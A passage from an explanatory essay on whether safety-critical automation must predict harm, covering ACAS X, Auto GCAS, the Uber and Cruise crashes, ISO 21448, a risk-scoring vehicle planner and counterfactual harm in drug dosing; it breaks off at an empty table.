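The ACAS X table stores a consequence value for every available action in every listed situation, and the system chooses an action by comparing these values. The table holds much more information than the single speed limit of an industrial arm. Someone examining it could learn a good deal about which encounters are dangerous and which manoeuvres help.

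Yet each entry in the table is only a total, which does not show how much of the penalty comes from the alert and how much from the risk of collision. In the invented example, an alert at a 5 per cent risk carries a penalty of 150 points, and so would staying silent at a 1.5 per cent risk, even though the alert brings a certain interruption and a smaller chance of collision. If the designers decided to double the penalty for alerts, they would have to recompute the table from the model, because they could not correct the entries one by one.

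ACAS X therefore satisfies Wallach and Allen's condition if stored totals count as "knowledge", but largely fails it on the strict reading, which requires prediction at run time. TCAS II meets the condition on the strict reading but appears to prevent fewer collisions than ACAS X, which is a problem for anyone who values run-time prediction for its own sake.

### Recovering a jet at the last moment

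A pilot who blacks out in a steep turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates too hard on a target can fly a working aircraft into the ground. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an open-source version, describes two main parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. A separate controller flies the escape manoeuvre when the monitor triggers it. On an F-16, the only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up.

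The system repeats a short loop:

1. Predict the path the jet would follow if the recovery started now.
2. Look up the height of the ground along that path.
3. If the path clears the ground by the required margin, do nothing and repeat.
4. If the margin is about to disappear, fly the recovery, then return control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows how late this can be. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second and uses up 100 metres. If the jet then pulls up with a net acceleration of $4g$, its path is an arc of radius

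$$r = \frac{v^2}{4g} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m},$$

and it loses another $r(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 137$ metres before it is level. The recovery needs 237 metres in all. At 600 metres above flat ground, the monitor does nothing, because the pilot still has 3.6 seconds in which to start the same manoeuvre. Over rising ground the time would be shorter, which is why the system needs the map.

Because the monitor acts late, it also doesn't need to assess the pilot's condition. The assumption is that a conscious pilot who had their bearings would already have reacted by then (Aviation Today, 2018). A camera that looked for signs of unconsciousness would have been more complicated, and it would have missed a pilot who was awake but staring at a target.

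### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS required it to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground, in that order of priority. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks below doing no harm because a false reading from an orientation sensor could make the system fly a healthy aircraft into a hillside. Auto GCAS therefore switches itself off when it cannot verify its sensors.

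The second requirement reflects how pilots behave. FAA VAIL Project notes that pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and that an unexpected pull-up may itself distract or disorient them. To take invented numbers, a system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but that pilots switched off on half their flights would prevent 49 per cent, fewer than a system that could prevent 80 per cent and that pilots always left on.

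This ranking differs from the weighting in ACAS X, where a large enough risk of collision always outweighs the nuisance of an alert, though the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied for the FAA how to certify such systems for light aircraft. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, they accept that some needless activations will happen. They also accept a small chance that the system will cause a crash, provided it prevents many more, and they express this condition with the risk ratio, which they borrow from TCAS.

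"Do no harm" here means not creating a danger where there was none, so applying the rule means comparing what the system does with what would have happened without it. A failure to rescue does not break this rule, although it can end in the pilot's death, as a bad rescue can.

### Pilots saved and pilots missed

By the latest official count, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL). In one case reported by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the recovery of a student's F-16 began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery.

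Counting a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious. The count doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failures. FAA VAIL Project adds that F-16s had no such accidents in the more than eight years after the system was installed. AFRL says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of F-16 deaths, but the 98 per cent figure describes its expected performance rather than its record.

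Before the Air Force installed it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, they would rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron was still working on fixes for problems found in the field.

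The most obvious gap is aircraft without the system. At first the Air Force could install it only in jets with compatible digital computers. Air Force Reserve Command describes a 2001 crash that killed a test pilot, Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer. A later commander of George's squadron said an automatic recovery could have saved them. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will now fit the system to two types of jet. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no plans to put the system on airliners in the near future.

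Auto GCAS also predicts only one kind of harm. It compares the recovery path with the ground, so it could pull a jet up towards another aircraft. AFRL has worked on a system that handles both dangers, but it had not entered service when AFRL reported an earlier count of 11 pilots saved.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor like the governor described earlier switches control to a trusted backup when the main controller is about to go wrong. In an F-16 the main controller is the pilot, but it could as easily be a neural network, because the monitor checks only where the aircraft is going.

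Let $S$ be the set of states from which the backup manoeuvre succeeds. The aircraft starts in $S$, and at each step the monitor predicts whether the controller's next action could take it out of $S$. If so, the backup takes over while the aircraft is still in $S$. The aircraft can therefore always recover, whatever the controller does. Engineers have to check the monitor's prediction, the backup manoeuvre and the switch from the controller to the backup, but don't have to understand the controller.

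The argument fails if the prediction is wrong, so the monitor needs a safeguard too. LeClair and colleagues recommend that on light aircraft Auto GCAS should send its commands through an independent autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft can turn or pitch. A faulty command would then produce a manoeuvre at normal rates, giving the pilot time to disconnect the system. They flew a prototype for 61.3 hours. It avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical software deficiencies.

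A monitor could check a stored table's instructions in the same way. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking each ACAS X instruction during flight against the regions proved safe, and replacing any that fail. The table would still balance safety against nuisance, and a small set of formulas would catch errors like the "do not climb" instruction. The guarantee would hold only when the proof's assumptions do, including the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight.

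Auto GCAS poses a problem for both sides of the dispute about harm. Like the car that predicts a collision and brakes, it is a safety function that works by prediction, so it also meets Wallach and Allen's condition. An engineer who wants to protect an unconscious pilot over mountains has little choice but to use prediction, because a fixed height limit high enough to be safe in every dive would stop pilots from flying low.

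### Storing predictions or making them in flight

Limited data storage held back both systems, even Auto GCAS, which makes its predictions in flight. The table behind ACAS X would not have been feasible when engineers first developed TCAS. Auto GCAS worked in a prototype F-16 in the mid-1980s, but NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, says that data storage was too limited for operational aircraft. The Air Force took nearly 30 years to introduce it. Auto GCAS's predictions take little computing power because a fighter has only one escape manoeuvre. Slower aircraft cannot climb as steeply, so their monitors have to predict at least three: straight ahead, left and right.

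Engineers can tabulate encounters between aircraft because the air is much the same everywhere. Seven quantities describe the situation for the ACAS X table, whether the aircraft are over Paris or the Pacific. The ground is different in every place. Suppose a table had to allow for the ground height at 20 points ahead of the aircraft, with ten possible values at each. The number of entries would grow by a factor of

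$$10^{20},$$

for every combination of speed and direction. It is far easier to store one map and calculate the path when needed.

The two systems are hard to check for different reasons. A table never changes in flight, so engineers can inspect every entry before anyone relies on it, and they can correct errors by loading a new table without rewriting the software. But a table has so many entries that checking them can take a long time. An early table took ten minutes to compute on a single processor thread, whereas Jeannin and colleagues needed about eight days on 480 processor cores to check a later one. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proofs behind that check also took hundreds of hours of human work, and offers a way to automate the geometry. Auto GCAS has no table of this kind, and the rule it uses to compare a path with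 the ground is fairly easy to check. But engineers also need evidence that the predicted paths are accurate at every speed and weight, and that the map is right.

Run-time prediction has an advantage over stored prediction in conditions the designers didn't model, as long as its inputs reflect those conditions. If an F-16 flies into a valley that no engineer considered, Auto GCAS can predict its recovery there as well as anywhere else, provided the valley is on the map. ACAS X has no comparable way to recognise a parallel approach that its model left out. But if the map is missing a new tower, or damage prevents the jet from pulling up as hard as predicted, Auto GCAS can wrongly predict that a path is safe.

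Auto GCAS switches off when it cannot verify its sensors, which is sensible because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. Switching off would be less sensible on a drone, which has nobody on board to see hazards. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes versions of the collision avoidance system for large and small unmanned aircraft.

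## Automated driving: two accidents and a planner that estimates harm

Uber's tests of automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, relied on a person to take over in an emergency, much as Auto GCAS relies on the pilot when it switches off. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The operator in the driving seat was looking down at her phone.

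The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the accident from the car's logs and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is useful evidence about Wallach and Allen's claim because the car predicted at run time where other road users would go, and changed its plan if their paths crossed its own.

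### How the Uber car lost the pedestrian's path

The car made its forecasts in three steps. First, its radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected an object. The software then classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Finally, it predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

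Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position does not give a speed or direction, so the software had to start tracking her again each time.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
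| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, but the car delays its response |
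| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Delay ends; car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Taken together, her positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane. But the software never had more than a short run of them, and whenever it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road, not across it.

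The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross roads in such places. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they had encountered them during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the company had not included this hazard in the software's list of goals.

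### A correct prediction that the car didn't use

With 1.2 seconds left, the software correctly predicted a collision. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms and expected the operator to take over if the danger was real, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

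After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when it predicted the collision. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, so even if it had immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed

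$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ m}$$

to stop. It would still have hit her, but at

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 18 mph instead of 39. That would have cut the energy of the impact to roughly a fifth.

The real software couldn't have braked that abruptly, because it limited how fast braking could build up. At 5 metres per second cubed, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to develop, longer than the time left. Without the one-second delay but with that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay, raised the limit to 20 and also had the car brake to reduce the severity of impacts. With all three changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 24 mph.

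The car failed both parts of Wallach and Allen's condition. For more than four seconds it lacked correct information about the consequences of driving on, and once it had that information, it didn't use it to choose the less harmful action. Better prediction would have fixed the first failure, but even without it, the rule "brake as hard as possible if a collision is coming" would have reduced the harm from the second.

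### The protection that Uber removed

The Volvo had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system turned these features off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the accident with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the accident on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided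 the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator was another layer of protection. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

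They also blamed how Uber had set up her job. People monitor automation badly, and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable, because failures are rare. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then moved to one. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it returned to two operators, installed a system that detects when the driver looks away, and got Volvo's braking to work alongside its own software.

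Critics of machine ethics could reasonably cite Tempe, because ordinary safety engineering would probably have saved the woman without any moral reasoning in the car. But it is a poor example of safety without prediction, because Volvo's braking system has to predict a collision before it acts, as Auto GCAS does.

Uber's later software might have prevented the accident by itself. It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, it recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Safety engineering still has a role, because the new predictor might also fail to predict what the next unusual road user does.

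### The first impact in San Francisco

The second accident involved a car with no operator. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph.

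Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on the accident and the engineering consultants Exponent to write a technical analysis, and published both documents (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a law school research centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The safety engineer Philip Koopman pieced the two documents together and, in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

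About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it checked these paths only against its own. It did not predict what would happen if the two collided, so it was still accelerating gently when she landed in its lane.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. The conclusion about the robotaxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before reaching her to avoid all contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so braking then would have left about two seconds to spare.

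Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's behaviour before anyone was hurt. While the pedestrian was walking through its lane, it more than doubled its speed because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected, and he points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Following that rule would have been safer here than relying on an accurate prediction.

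### How the robotaxi dragged her

The robotaxi braked to a stop with the pedestrian underneath it. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent traces this to a sequence of errors:

1. The car detected a collision and estimated its severity, which it ranked by the likelihood of injury. The estimate depended partly on which side of the car had been hit.
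2. To find the side, it used the position at which it had last tracked the object. Just before impact, the lidar could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the tracked position was wrong, and the car recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. For a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For this supposedly milder one, its rules told it to pull over in the outermost lane.
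4. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map meant that it didn't accept its position as a suitable place to stop.

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. About four seconds after the first impact, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheels' speeds put the car into a fault mode that made it stop. Koopman says it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

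Unlike the industrial arm and the aircraft systems, this car estimated harm at run time. But it estimated the harm from a collision that had already happened, then looked up the response its designers had stored for that level of severity. Wallach and Allen's condition requires a prediction of what the response would do, which the car didn't make.

### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

Pulling over was supposed to be the safe option. The industry calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk may not be the lowest available, and the document that defines the term disclaims any safety purpose.

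Designers have a good reason to move a stopped car out of traffic, since another driver may run into it and it may block an ambulance. That reasoning assumes that nothing is under the car. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody is trapped there, $D$ the harm of dragging them, and $W$ the expected harm of waiting in the lane. Moving is the less harmful choice only if

$$pD < W.$$

If dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as the expected harm of a short wait, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in a thousand. The chance is probably that low after an ordinary breakdown, but there are no grounds for assuming so when the car has just hit something it couldn't identify. Cruise's software was already supposed to treat any such object as a vulnerable person.

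Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also argues that it should wait for a remote operator. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound from the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), says that waiting for the remote staff's confirmation, or having a safety driver in the car, could have avoided the dragging entirely.

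A waiting car can block traffic, as stranded robotaxis had already done in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged designers to get cars moving quickly. He thinks a brief wait is worth the disruption, which seems right for the rare cases in which a car has hit a person or an unknown object.

This remedy supports Wallach and Allen's critics more than it supports their claim. "Don't move after a collision until somebody has checked" is an interlock, and a car could follow it without predicting anything. Somebody still has to work out whether moving would hurt anyone, but the remote operator can do that from the video. The Tempe accident showed that such an arrangement depends on the operator's attention, although looking carefully at one stopped car is easier than watching an uneventful road for hours.

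California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In its order, the department said that the manoeuvre had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury" and accused Cruise of failing to disclose it. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### Hazards that arise without a fault

The NTSB found that Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco accident. In both cases, the software worked as its developers had designed it, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

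ISO 21448, published in 2022 as *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that remain when everything in a road vehicle works as designed. ISO's older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Koopman cites ISO 21448 because the lack of malfunctions in Cruise's car is no evidence that its design was safe.

The standard calls the underlying weaknesses *functional insufficiencies* and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficient specification leaves something out. Uber's, for example, didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. Insufficient performance means that a component doesn't work well enough in some conditions, as when Uber's classifier alternated between "vehicle" and "other". A weakness may do no harm until a *triggering condition* exposes it. In Tempe, the condition was a person walking a bicycle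 across the road at night.

Engineers who follow the standard look for such conditions, change the system's design or restrict its use, and test the result. They also try to find hazardous situations that nobody has listed, for example by driving long distances on real roads or generating random scenarios in simulation. They can never show that none remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

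ISO 21448 therefore addresses unforeseen situations without requiring the car to represent harm. It requires engineers to imagine the consequences, before the car is on the road and whenever new evidence arrives. The jaywalking case shows that this can fail even when people in the company have already imagined the hazard, because someone must also check whether the software allows for it.

### A planner that scores harm

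Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, give the car more of this work. Their planner generates many possible trajectories for the next few seconds, predicts where other road users could be, and estimates the risk that each trajectory imposes on each person. In simplified form, the risk to person $i$ from trajectory $\tau$ is

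$$R_i(\tau) = p_i(\tau) \times H_i(\tau),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision involving that person and $H_i$ is the harm they would be likely to suffer in it. The harm estimate takes into account the masses, the speeds and angle of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle around them.

Mass matters because the lighter party undergoes most of the change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second and they move off together, the pedestrian's speed changes by

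$$\frac{1500}{1500 + 75} \times 10 \approx 9.5 \text{ m/s},$$

and the car's by only about 0.5. The same collision can therefore be a small jolt for the passenger and a fatal blow for the pedestrian.

This planner meets Wallach and Allen's condition on the strict reading and, unlike Winfield's consequence engine, also weighs harms by their probabilities.

Estimating harm would have helped only at certain moments in the two accidents. While Uber's software was predicting that the woman would stay out of the car's lane, $p_i$ would have been close to zero, and multiplying it by even a very accurate estimate of harm would have given almost no risk. The probability would also be close to zero for a pedestrian under a robotaxi that has no record of her being there. In the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe, however, $p_i$ was close to one, so the risk depended almost entirely on $H_i$. Because $H_i$ falls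 as the car slows, the planner would have favoured hard braking, as would the simple rule to brake, even though braking couldn't prevent the collision.

The evidence for the planner comes from simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues demonstrate it in selected situations and use 2,000 simulated scenarios to examine how their ethical principles affect the risk to different road users. These tests can show that the planner distributes estimated risk as its designers intended, but not that it would reduce injuries, which also depends on how accurate its predictions and harm model are on real roads.

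### How to share risk among road users

A planner that estimates risk for each person needs a rule for combining the estimates. Geisslinger and colleagues use five principles. The planner should reduce the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep everyone's risk below an acceptable maximum. Different principles can lead to different trajectories, and Geisslinger and colleagues weight them against one another.

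Suppose a car has three ways to pass a cyclist on a narrow road. The numbers are invented and give each person's risk in arbitrary units.

| Trajectory | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Highest risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Near the oncoming lane | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Sudden swerve | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist. One that protects the worst-off person moves out towards the oncoming lane. One that only equalises risks swerves, even though swerving is worse for the passenger than either alternative and no better for anyone than passing close. This is a good reason not to use equality alone, and philosophers make the same objection to any theory that would make some people worse off merely to remove an inequality.

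The disagreement between the other two principles is harder to settle. Minimising total risk should lead to the fewest injuries over millions of journeys, but cyclists and pedestrians would bear much of the risk from cars that mainly benefit their passengers. One could argue that passengers should accept some extra risk to protect people outside the car, because the passengers chose to bring a heavy machine onto the road. But if buyers refuse to ride in such cars and drive themselves, total risk could rise further, particularly if the automated cars are safer than human drivers.

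Responsibility is also contentious. The pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco were breaking traffic rules, so a planner that discounts the risk to rule-breakers would give their safety less weight. This may seem fair to an adult who steps into the road on purpose, but it is much less fair to a child or someone whose judgement is impaired. A car can't reliably tell these people apart.

Equal treatment can conflict with minimising harm. An elderly person is usually more likely than a young adult to die in the same collision, so a harm model that included age would predict injuries better. But Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that cars in unavoidable accidents must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of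 injuries might be justifiable. A designer who accepts these rules has to leave out some information about consequences.

Whatever the designer decides, the weights are stored values, like the danger scores in Winfield's consequence engine.

### A collision near a school in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. The agency recorded that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle during the morning drop-off, and that Waymo reported minor injuries.

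According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver. Uber's design gave up this benefit in Tempe, where the car didn't brake hard unless it could prevent the collision altogether.

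The estimate comes from the company whose car hit the child, and it compares only how quickly the car and a human driver would have braked from the same speed. The regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street with young children about. A small difference in speed could have mattered a good deal. With steady braking over the same distance, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely from any speed up to

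$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}.$$

A stored limit of 15 mph outside schools at drop-off time might therefore have prevented the collision, without a better prediction of where the child would run.

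## Choosing a drug dose: harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Waymo defended its car by comparing the collision with an imagined one involving an attentive human driver. On a common philosophical view, every judgement of harm depends on such a comparison. If that is right, a machine could correctly predict the result of each of its actions and still be unable to tell which actions harm people. For example, the driving planner that scores injuries doesn't estimate whether the same person would have been hurt anyway.

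Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and 50 of them would recover without treatment. Doctors can give them treatment A or treatment B.

| Patients | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover untreated, and do recover | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Would recover untreated, but die | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Would die untreated, but recover | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Would die untreated, and do die | 50 | 20 | 10 |
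| Total recoveries | 50 | 80 | 80 |

B saves ten more people than A but kills ten who would have lived. The treatments look equally good if you see only the bottom row. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use an equivalent example in *Counterfactual harm* and say that doctors systematically prefer A. They cite no evidence for this, but the preference fits the medical maxim "first, do no harm".

### A formula for harm

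*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three accounts of harm. A person suffers harm on the counterfactual account if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, on the temporal account if she is worse off than before, and on the non-comparative account if she is badly off. Suppose a patient's pain is 4 out of 10 and would rise to 9 without a drug, but rises only to 6 with it. She has suffered harm on the temporal account, and also on the non-comparative account if pain of 6 makes her badly off, but not on the counterfactual account.

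Richens and colleagues adopt the counterfactual account and express it with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determines each outcome from the action and from hidden facts about the person. In their version of the example, half the patients can recover unaided, 40 per cent are resistant to A and 20 per cent are allergic to B, and these traits are independent of one another. One works out what would have happened to a patient by keeping her hidden facts the same and changing the action in the equations.

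Let $Y_a$ be the patient's outcome under action $a$, $U$ its value to her, and $\bar a$ a default action such as no treatment. The expected harm of $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(Y_a)\}\big].$$

The maximum ensures that only losses count, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Expected benefit has the same formula with the two values swapped. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, A has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why their recovery rates match.

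A harm-averse system chooses the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(Y_a)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h(a)],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm receives. A scores 0.8 and B scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the system prefers A for any $\lambda$ above zero. But suppose only B is available. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, so a system with $\lambda$ above 3 would withhold B, and 30 more patients in every 100 would die.

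Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects an average return of 100, with a standard deviation of 100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and refund her 80 dollars. An assistant that penalises the variance of the return never makes the trade. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. A harm-averse assistant with $\lambda$ of about 12 or more makes the trade, because it leaves Alice better off however the market moves. Cancelling would cost her money whenever the investment would have returned more than 80 dollars.

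### The theorem

A designer who knows about the allergy could score a death after B as worse than a death after A, and the machine would then choose A without any counterfactual reasoning. Richens and colleagues call a score a *factual objective* if it depends only on the action, the known circumstances and the outcome. Most reward functions are of this kind, including those trained with human feedback. But Richens and colleagues prove that for any factual objective, some change in conditions will make it harmful.

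The example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the treatments swap roles in a second population, so that A saves 40 and kills 10 while B saves 30 and kills nobody. The recovery rates are still 50, 80 and 80, so a factual objective gives A and B the same average scores as in the first population. If it scores A higher, it causes needless deaths in the second population, and if it scores B higher, it does so in the first. If it scores them equally, it allows the harmful choice in both. Retraining the machine on the second population doesn't help, because the outcome data are the same.

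The theorem has several assumptions:

- A structural causal model describes the situation, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
- For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. Someone who would rather die treated than survive untreated doesn't meet this condition.
- The change affects only how actions lead to outcomes.
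- The objective stays the same after the change, although the machine may retrain.

Richens and colleagues write that such machines are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. The guarantee is only that at least one such change exists for each objective, not that the change is likely. A policy counts as harmful only if another action would do at least as well on average with less expected harm. An objective counts as harmful even if a harmful policy ties for its highest score, so a machine with that objective might hurt nobody if it happened to choose a different top-scoring policy.

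The proof compares only actions other than the default, so it also needs a condition missing from the theorem's statement. A machine that always took the default action could never cause harm by this definition, and its objective, "take the default", is factual. The theorem therefore applies to machines that must choose between other actions, such as two treatments.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm-averse objective is never harmful in this sense, whatever the conditions. But the machine must have the correct causal model for its current conditions, and it couldn't learn from outcome data alone which of the two populations it was treating. The designer could also change the score from outside the machine. If she learned that patients were now reacting badly to A, she could reverse the penalties, and the machine would again choose correctly with a factual objective.

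### A dose of aripiprazole

To test their method on real data, Richens and colleagues used a published meta-analysis of randomised trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The meta-analysis models the improvement in a patient's symptoms as

$$Y = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a) + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the daily dose in milligrams, $f$ is a smooth curve, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary randomly around their averages, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The average improvement rises with the dose, levels off and then falls. The researchers measured harm against a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if her symptoms end up worse than they would have been without it.

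The standard method chooses the dose with the greatest average improvement, 19.3 mg a day. The harm-averse method with $\lambda = 100$ chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the standard one can reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. That is a lower dose than 17.3 mg, as a calculation from their published parameters shows:

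| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
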